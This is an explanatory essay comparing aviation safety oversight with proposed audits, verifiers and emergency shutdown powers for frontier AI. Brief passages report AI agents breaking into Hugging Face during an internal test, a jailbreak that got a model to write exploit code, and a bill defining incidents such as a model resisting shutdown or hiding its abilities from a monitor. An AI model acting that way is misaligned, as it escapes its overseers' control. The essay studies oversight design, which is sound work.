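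The difference matters a great deal across a fleet. Airlines had 387 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded them. If each flew eight hours a day, the fleet would complete 100,000 hours in about 32 days. The "major" class allows a failure once per 100,000 hours, so a failure at exactly that rate would occur about once a month.

The classification depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that they would recognise the problem and start correcting it within a few seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a faulty vane would set off, so the test pilots faced an easier problem than an airline crew would. One Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee criticised Boeing for not sharing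 that result with the FAA, although the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. It had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX, and it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need it. Boeing employees noted in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function might bring more certification work and training, so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. The House committee found that a Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA had agreed to the plan.

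In 2016 Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA officials responsible for training agreed, believing MCAS was still the weaker, high-speed version. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but important certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change.

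Three reviews examined how this could happen. The first was by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, led by former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart. In his covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Hart asks whether poor communication helped MCAS go from fairly harmless to much more aggressive without anyone dealing with the consequences. The panel found that the FAA was unable to judge Boeing's proposed certification work because of its "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). It also found that the FAA had put too few specialists on the new design, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

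The second review, by the House committee's Democratic staff, was harsher. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it regulated. The inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

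The charge of regulatory capture is hard to prove, because a friendly regulator and an overstretched one can make the same mistakes. The finding that everyone followed the process is better supported and in some ways more worrying. Hart's panel traced part of the problem to the rule for modified aircraft, which lets a manufacturer show compliance only for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The panel thought this worked for separate changes but didn't account for their combined effects. Hart wrote that meeting every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

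In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of the ODA members who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Engineers in that position may not tell the regulator about a fault they know of.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots, who had never heard of the system, tried to counter it each time. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people aboard died. An alert should have warned the crew that the two vanes disagreed, but a software error that Boeing had known about since 2017 had disabled it on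 most MAX aircraft.

On 10 March 2019 a vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. By then pilots had instructions to cut the electric power to the stabiliser and turn it by hand. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. The power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard.

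Boeing later changed the software to compare both vanes, act only once for each high reading and never overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. These changes required no new science, and an FAA engineer who had known the full design in 2016 could have asked for them.

### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. A manufacturer still selects the members of its ODA, but the FAA now has to approve each one. The FAA can fine managers who interfere with the members' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. For critical features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates any findings.

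These changes directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but they also give the FAA more work. Two months after the act passed, Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency still struggled with limited engineering resources. The inspector general doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious danger at Boeing's ODA. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

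The act also created an expert panel to examine safety culture at manufacturers with delegated powers. Its report, which made 53 recommendations, came out in February 2024, seven weeks after the cover over an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The experts found a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior managers and other employees. Boeing had reorganised its ODA so that managers had fewer chances to pressure its members, but the company could still punish them through pay or layoff rankings.

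The FAA has since returned some of the powers it took from Boeing. After the crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. In late September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The certificate confirms that a new aircraft matches the design the FAA approved. It would not have exposed the MCAS problem, because the aircraft that crashed matched that design. The FAA also renewed Boeing's ODA in 2025, but for three years instead of the usual five.

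### Illinois and California choose private auditors

Lawmakers have begun to require or encourage outside checks on frontier developers, usually by private firms. The assessors aren't the developer's employees, which removes one weakness of Boeing's ODA, but the developer still usually chooses and pays them.

Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the frontier AI laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

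Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

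The audit provisions allow a developer to hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants repeat work has a reason to be lenient. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and sends the redacted copy to the state. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither the auditor nor the state can use the audit to block a release.

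The auditor's job is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework. Hart's distinction between compliance and safety matters even more here, because a developer with a weak framework could pass every audit. The audits would still be useful, because they should expose a company that ignores its published promises.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a recognised class of private assessor, the independent verification organisation. By 2028 a state agency must write criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for removing them. Under the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The assessed company may pay its assessor market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the outcome. An assessor gets only the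 access the developer agrees to.

A developer might still want an assessment because a court can consider it in a lawsuit over harm caused by the model. This incentive is sensible but likely to appeal most to developers who already expect to pass.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029 these auditors must join a public register, and the state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have extended the ban to 12 months after the audit. The longer ban would have been better, because an auditor who hopes to join the company soon after the audit has much the same conflict of interest as one who applies during it.

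### Federal verifiers with access to government

The most ambitious plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives, which would require two checks. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate, which the Illinois audit does not do.

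The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and each developer would choose one. A verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to disclose in its report any material limit on what it saw. It would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Boeing's engineers could learn something alarming without the FAA hearing of it, and simultaneous reporting would make a similar gap less likely between an AI developer and the department.

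The bill also covers systems that change after approval. If a new capability or a change to the model undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must report it within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The FAA had no comparable warning when Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016.

A verifier could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. In less urgent cases, the verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to respond. Only the US Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general could go to court to seek fines, mainly for violations of the procedures.

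The standard verifiers would apply is also looser than aviation's. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore approve a very useful model despite a serious danger. The FAA doesn't allow a higher chance of a crash for an aircraft that carries more passengers.

The bill has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own audit duties, which puts laws like Illinois's in doubt. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November to let states keep stronger rules, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that no bill text has followed.

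### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have voluntarily offered closer scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff could hear about a risky change before it appears in any report.

Boeing's ODA members worked inside the company, yet the FAA still didn't learn what it needed to know. Access helps only if evaluators can report outside the company without losing their jobs. The FAA's own inspectors also work inside Boeing's factories, but the government pays them and Boeing cannot remove them. An AI developer that invites evaluators can choose people it likes and later ask them to leave, unless it gives up those rights in a contract.

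| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the assessor | Who can end the assessor's role | Access | Who can refuse approval or stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's ODA since the 2020 act | Boeing, with FAA approval of each member | Boeing or the FAA | That of an employee | The FAA |
| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary, with limits on copying | Nobody, on the strength of an audit |
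| California verification organisation | Usually the developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer; the state can withdraw the designation | Whatever the developer agrees to | Nobody |
| *FRONTIER Act* verification organisation | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer; the Commerce Department can revoke the licence | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
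| Voluntary embedded evaluator | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer |

### Can government judge the assessors?

Supporters of private verification make much the same argument as supporters of delegation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the federal bill would use the expertise and greater capacity of the AI industry's specialists, and that the Commerce Department would license them and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, expects competing firms to improve their methods faster than lawmakers could rewrite technical rules. Both are probably right about speed. Some in the industry think even this goes too far. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes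 a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

Competition improves a service when customers want it to be good. A developer may want a careful verifier, but it also wants to release its model on time, and it can switch to a firm that finds fewer problems. To counter this, the federal bill would revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which weakens their incentive to be careful. Catastrophes should also be rare, so a careless firm could stay in business for years before anything exposed it.

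In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard contracts to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry in either direction. They also call for urgent work on how auditors could depend less on income from the companies they audit. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they might gain from a law requiring more audits. But these proposals are easier to trust because they would restrict those organisations' own business.

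The regulator could reduce this dependence by assigning each developer a verifier and paying the verifier from a levy on the industry. The federal bill already has the Commerce Department charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so a second fee would not be a big change. Developers would no longer be free to choose a firm that understands their systems, but they could keep some control by objecting to a verifier that lacked the right skills or had a conflict of interest.

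Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest is the best of current practice, and an auditor at that level still relies heavily on what the company provides. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels. Requiring an audit by law in 2028 therefore wouldn't ensure that it is reliable.

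Private assessment therefore still needs a public body that can recognise bad work. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, Hart's panel concluded that with enough FAA involvement "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". The FAA did not meet that condition with 40-odd people overseeing 1,500, even though the overseers had decades of written rules to work from.

For AI, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that inspects the accountants of public companies. It would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could revoke a poor auditor's accreditation. Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department would license private verifiers and could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, but a private verifier would carry out the new assessment too. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already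 has staff who test models. Congress could give them the right to choose a sample of each verifier's tests and repeat them with the same access to the model that the verifier had.

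## Can an unsafe AI model be grounded like an aircraft?

Some faults get past certification and appear only once airlines are flying the aircraft, so the FAA keeps powers over a design after approving it. It can order a repair or, in the worst cases, ground the aircraft, which means no plane of that type may fly until the fault is dealt with.

### What happens when a fault appears

The FAA relies on reports to find these faults. A manufacturer that learns of certain serious failures, such as a flight-control malfunction that interferes with normal control, generally has 24 hours to tell the agency. Airlines separately report faults they find in service. FAA engineers then estimate how often a fault is likely to recur across the fleet and how much harm it could do.

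If a fault is unsafe and likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive. This is a binding rule on what owners must inspect, repair or change, and by when. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first. In urgent cases it can skip that step and send an emergency directive straight to the owners.

Some directives let aircraft keep flying until a deadline, while others prohibit flight until the work is done. The FAA can also issue an emergency order, which takes effect at once. To do so, it must determine that a safety emergency requires immediate action, but it doesn't need to know what the repair will be.

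### The 737 MAX in 2019

After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA made a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November and issued an emergency directive two days later (FAA, 2020). The directive required pilots to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved when it shouldn't. The FAA also told Boeing to work on the software, but the aircraft kept flying in the meantime. In an analysis that December, which the House committee later made public, the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

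The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed on 10 March 2019. China grounded its MAX aircraft the next day, while the FAA told other regulators that it would act if the data showed a need. The United States grounded the MAX on 13 March, hours after Canada joined about 40 other countries in barring it, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*.

The FAA was waiting for evidence that connected the two crashes. It received satellite tracking data on 11 March and worked on it until the early hours of 13 March. That day, wreckage from the site showed that the aircraft had been configured in a way that would have armed MCAS, which works only with the wing flaps up. Earlier information had suggested otherwise, according to the inspector general's report quoted by AVweb. In its order, the FAA still claimed only "some similarities" between the crashes and a possible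 shared cause.

Some FAA engineers in Seattle had wanted to ground the aircraft sooner. One drafted an analysis on 12 March that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. MarketBeat (2023) quotes an FAA official who said the analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days. At a constant rate, the chance over the three days between the crash and the order was about 1.4 percent. The estimate was preliminary, and other countries were already reducing the risk by grounding their own aircraft.

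CNN (2023) reported that the inspector general found the FAA had followed its usual process by waiting for detailed data, but called that process "outdated". The FAA wanted evidence that the MAX was unsafe before grounding it. Other regulators wanted evidence that it was safe, which was the better approach after two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. Still, the three-day wait did less harm than the November decision to rely on pilots until the software was ready.

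The grounding lasted 20 months, until 18 November 2020. This time the FAA delegated none of the compliance findings on the MCAS changes to Boeing. More than 40 FAA staff had spent over 60,000 hours on the review by August 2020, and they found problems beyond MCAS, including wires that ran too close together. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), a new airworthiness directive replaced the emergency order for existing US aircraft. Airlines had to complete the required changes, maintenance and pilot training before flying those aircraft again. Other countries decided for themselves when to let the MAX return.

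### The 737 MAX 9 in 2024

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The crew landed safely with all 177 people aboard, according to American Machinist. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day.

This time the FAA acted after a single event. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) gives the loss of the plug as the reason, and the agency judged that the same danger was likely to exist in other aircraft. Investigators did not yet know why the plug had come off, but anyone could see that it was missing, and inspectors could check the other aircraft for the same fault.

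Alaska had quickly returned 18 of its aircraft to service because mechanics had recently inspected their plugs (Flightradar24, 2024). The directive required an FAA-approved method, so the airline had to take them out of service again. The FAA approved the full inspection and maintenance procedure on 24 January, and Alaska resumed flights two days later, 20 days after the order.

The FAA acted faster on a missing panel that had killed nobody than on two fatal crashes. A software fault like the one in MCAS leaves no broken part in the wreckage, so it took longer to establish a link between the crashes. Faults in AI models are more like the MCAS fault than the missing panel, so a regulator that waits for a full explanation of a model's behaviour could wait a very long time.

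### What a government could switch off

Most people use the leading AI models through servers run by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within minutes. This is easier than grounding an aircraft, since the 2019 order had to let flights already in the air land first. The developer can also block one user, disable one capability or return customers to an older version.

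A government could also act earlier by ordering a developer to stop a training run, which would be more like halting test flights. Or it could bar a model from its own market while people elsewhere kept using it, as many countries did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The European Commission has the clearest standing power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the act, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or reduce a serious systemic risk. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself, open a structured dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. These powers resemble an airworthiness directive more than an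 emergency order.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The United States has no comparable law, but in June 2026 its use of export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, caused two models to go offline. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while a small group of trusted partners used Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity.

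On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls this way.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards but no new danger. But this account comes from the company whose product was offline, and the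 government has not published its own assessment.

The suspension ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

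Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models. In the same period, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, a milder restriction, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), appeared in the Federal Register five days after the grounding. It set out the evidence for the grounding, the penalties and how to challenge the order in court. It didn't list the repairs, because the FAA did not yet know them. By contrast, Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. De Mooy adds that customers lost a critical supplier without published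 criteria or a defined way to get it back.

Foreign customers had even less say, because no other government could restore a model that Anthropic had switched off in response to an American order. In 2019, by contrast, each country decided when the MAX could fly in its own airspace.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent law. It objects that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases if that were the general standard. That is plausible, because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak. A regulator therefore needs a way to tell minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

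Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily someone could find and use it. The scale could serve the same purpose as severity classes for aircraft failures, but the companies are writing it for their own products.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

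Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, argues that the June episode showed the need for a proper emergency power. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), he complains that the government had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, though Lieu wanted a vote before the congressional session ended.

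The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop or restrict their systems. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, much longer than the 24 hours that aircraft manufacturers get.

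The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in its draft of 13 July, lists four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitor
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

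If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that one of these had happened, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, much as investigators preserve wreckage. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, the same period the FAA's 2019 order allowed.

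| Power | Who decides | What must be true first | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order | FAA Administrator | An emergency requires immediate action | Fines per flight; an airline can lose its operating certificate |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
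| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | A national security concern, with no published threshold for AI models | Fines, and prison for wilful violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Up to $20 million a day |

The Secretary could use the bill's emergency power only after an incident, which makes it narrower than the FAA's. Loss of control and concealment count as incidents even if nobody gets hurt, but a newly discovered jailbreak would probably not count until someone used it to cause serious harm. The bill would therefore probably not have allowed the June suspension, which Lieu cites in arguing for the bill. Congress could fix this by allowing a short, limited order when there is good evidence that an incident is likely.

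### Models that a shutdown order would miss

The bill might also not cover the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the model involved had not yet been offered to anyone.

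The exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding their abilities, and a developer shouldn't face an emergency order when the testers succeed. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". A clearer rule would exclude a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

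Aviation regulators have some control over testing. While the MAX was grounded, Boeing needed FAA permission for test flights and couldn't carry passengers on them. An AI developer needs no similar permission to train a powerful model or test it internally. None of the AI powers in the table explicitly covers stopping a training run, and a government that could stop one would still have to know about the danger in time.

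Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes the models even harder to ground because anyone can download, copy and run them on their own computers. In 2024 the FAA could send its directive to every known US owner of a MAX 9, but nobody keeps a register of everyone who has downloaded a model, and the developer cannot force those people to install a fix. Anthropic's new classifier works because requests pass through systems the company controls, whereas someone running a downloaded model can leave the classifier out.

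A government could still order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. This would reduce ordinary use, but it would do little to stop people who already have a copy and want to use it for an attack. The Kill Switch bill, as drafted, covers companies that offer access through a hosted service or something similar, so it may not apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

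Suspending Fable 5 in June does not appear to have put the demonstrated ability out of reach, because other models reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests. One was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights. A regulator can reliably enforce decisions about such a model only until its weights are published, so the evidence of safety has to be ready before then.

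## How does an independent board find the cause of a crash?

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had fully explained its crashes. In the United States, explaining a crash is a separate job that belongs to the NTSB. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard in the deadliest US aviation accident since 2001. The FAA had designed the helicopter's route and employed the air traffic controllers, so the NTSB had to investigate the regulator as well as the pilots.

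### From the crash site to the public file

An airline must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and recorders until investigators take charge of them. The NTSB keeps a rota of specialists, called the Go Team, on call at all hours. A senior investigator leads the team, and each specialist runs a group that investigates one subject, such as the engines, air traffic control, the weather or the crew's performance. After a major accident, a board member goes with the team and speaks to the press. In Washington, that board member was Todd Inman. If a crash turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

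The NTSB examines flight recorders at its laboratory in Washington, which handled 529 recording devices in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* After the Washington collision, the helicopter's voice recorder showed that the crew had not received everything the controller said. About two minutes before impact, the controller warned them about a jet "circling" to runway 33. The word "circling" did not come through on the helicopter's radio, so the crew had less reason to expect the jet to cross their path. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the radio switch at that moment and blocked the words. An investigator with only the tower's recording might have concluded that the crew had ignored a clear instruction.

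Investigators also work by elimination. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that investigators had found no mechanical failure in either aircraft and no sign that fatigue or illness had affected the crews or controllers. They also ruled out a staff shortage that night as a cause. The tower was below its staffing target, but enough controllers were on duty to handle helicopters and aeroplanes separately. The supervisor had left one controller to do both jobs, and that controller was handling 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision.

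Each group writes a factual report, which the NTSB places in a public file called a docket. The NTSB can also question witnesses at a public hearing, as it did in this case. Outsiders can therefore check much of the evidence and see whether it supports the board's conclusions.

### Experts with something to lose

The NTSB has about 400 employees. Pages on its website give different figures for its aviation caseload, from 1,200 to 2,000 accidents and incidents a year. It cannot employ an expert on every engine and flight computer, so it makes other organisations "parties" to an investigation, and their engineers join its specialist groups. The parties usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, and the FAA is a party by law. A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

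The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the limits on parties to an investigation. Party members report to the NTSB and must have technical knowledge that it needs. Lawyers may not take part. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy, but they do not take part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They can propose their own findings, which go into the public docket.

A manufacturer that helps to investigate a crash may later have to defend the same aircraft in court. The best-known problem arose after TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank. Air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank had heated the vapour. Boeing had studied this kind of heating in 1980 on a military version of the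 747, but the NTSB did not receive the study until 1999, about three years into the investigation. Investigators could not request the study earlier because they didn't know it existed, whether Boeing had hidden it or overlooked it.

The NTSB had meanwhile asked RAND, a research organisation, to review its methods. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) concluded that the party system was necessary because the NTSB could not understand a complex aircraft without help from the people who built it. It also found that the system was exposed to conflicts of interest. RAND recommended strengthening the system and widening the board's statements of cause.

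The parties' conflicting interests give good protection against a biased reading of the evidence, since a pilots' union has every reason to notice a design fault and a manufacturer has every reason to notice a pilot's mistake. They give only weak protection against missing evidence, because often only one party knows what is missing. More engineers from universities and government laboratories would make the NTSB less dependent on the parties for analysis, though it would still need the manufacturer's files.

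The FAA posed a similar problem in the Washington investigation. According to Homendy's testimony, the agency repeatedly gave incomplete answers or failed to supply information, even after agreeing to do so. The NTSB could not have excluded the FAA, which was a party to the investigation by law, but it still blamed the agency.

### The vote, and what the board may not do

NTSB staff write the draft report, and the board members vote on it, including its statement of probable cause. For major accidents, they vote at a public meeting, where neither the parties nor the victims' families may intervene. A staff director can approve reports on smaller accidents.

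The board met to consider the Washington collision on 27 January 2026, 363 days after the crash. It approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). That was fast for such a large case. The NTSB generally aims to finish an investigation in 12 to 24 months, and the TWA 800 investigation took about four years.

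The NTSB doesn't have to wait for the final report to warn people. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, it issued two urgent recommendations. One asked the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway it passed. Three days later, the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts. The NTSB accepted this as more than it had asked for.

The NTSB cannot make rules or punish anyone, but it can subpoena witnesses and documents and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the law requires the department to send a formal written reply within 90 days, even if it rejects the recommendation.

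Congress also barred the use of the board's reports, including its finding of probable cause, in lawsuits for damages. This gives companies less reason to fight over every word of that finding. Courts can still admit the investigators' factual reports, so a jury may hear an engineer's account of a mistake.

The international rules, in Annex 13 to ICAO's founding treaty, likewise make prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and exclude blame and liability. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative, so the NTSB usually takes part when a Boeing crashes abroad. Investigators should publish a final report within 12 months if they can (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*).

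The "no blame" rule is hard to follow in practice, since a statement of cause that names an organisation looks a lot like blame. But the rule does affect how far an investigation goes. A court can stop once it knows who broke a duty and owes money, while an investigator who wants to prevent the next crash has to ask why the mistake was possible and whether someone else could make it.

### What the board found in Washington

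The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a published path, Route 4. It was supposed to stay at or below 200 feet but collided with the jet at about 278 feet. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate a working altimeter could be. The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice told the controller that he could see the jet and would keep clear of it, a practice known as visual separation. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet among the lights of several approaching aircraft.

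The helicopter was flying too high, the crew did not see the danger and the controller was overloaded. The NTSB also asked why the route left so little room for error. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33, less than the length of the jet. The gap was even smaller further out over the river.

Many people and systems had picked up signs of the danger. Homendy's testimony describes what they recorded and how the FAA responded.

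| Source of warning | What it showed | What the FAA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that flags risky encounters | Helicopters and aeroplanes within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically 390 times a month, October 2021 to December 2024 | Reviewers looked mainly for broken rules, and classed none of 874 flagged cases as near collisions |
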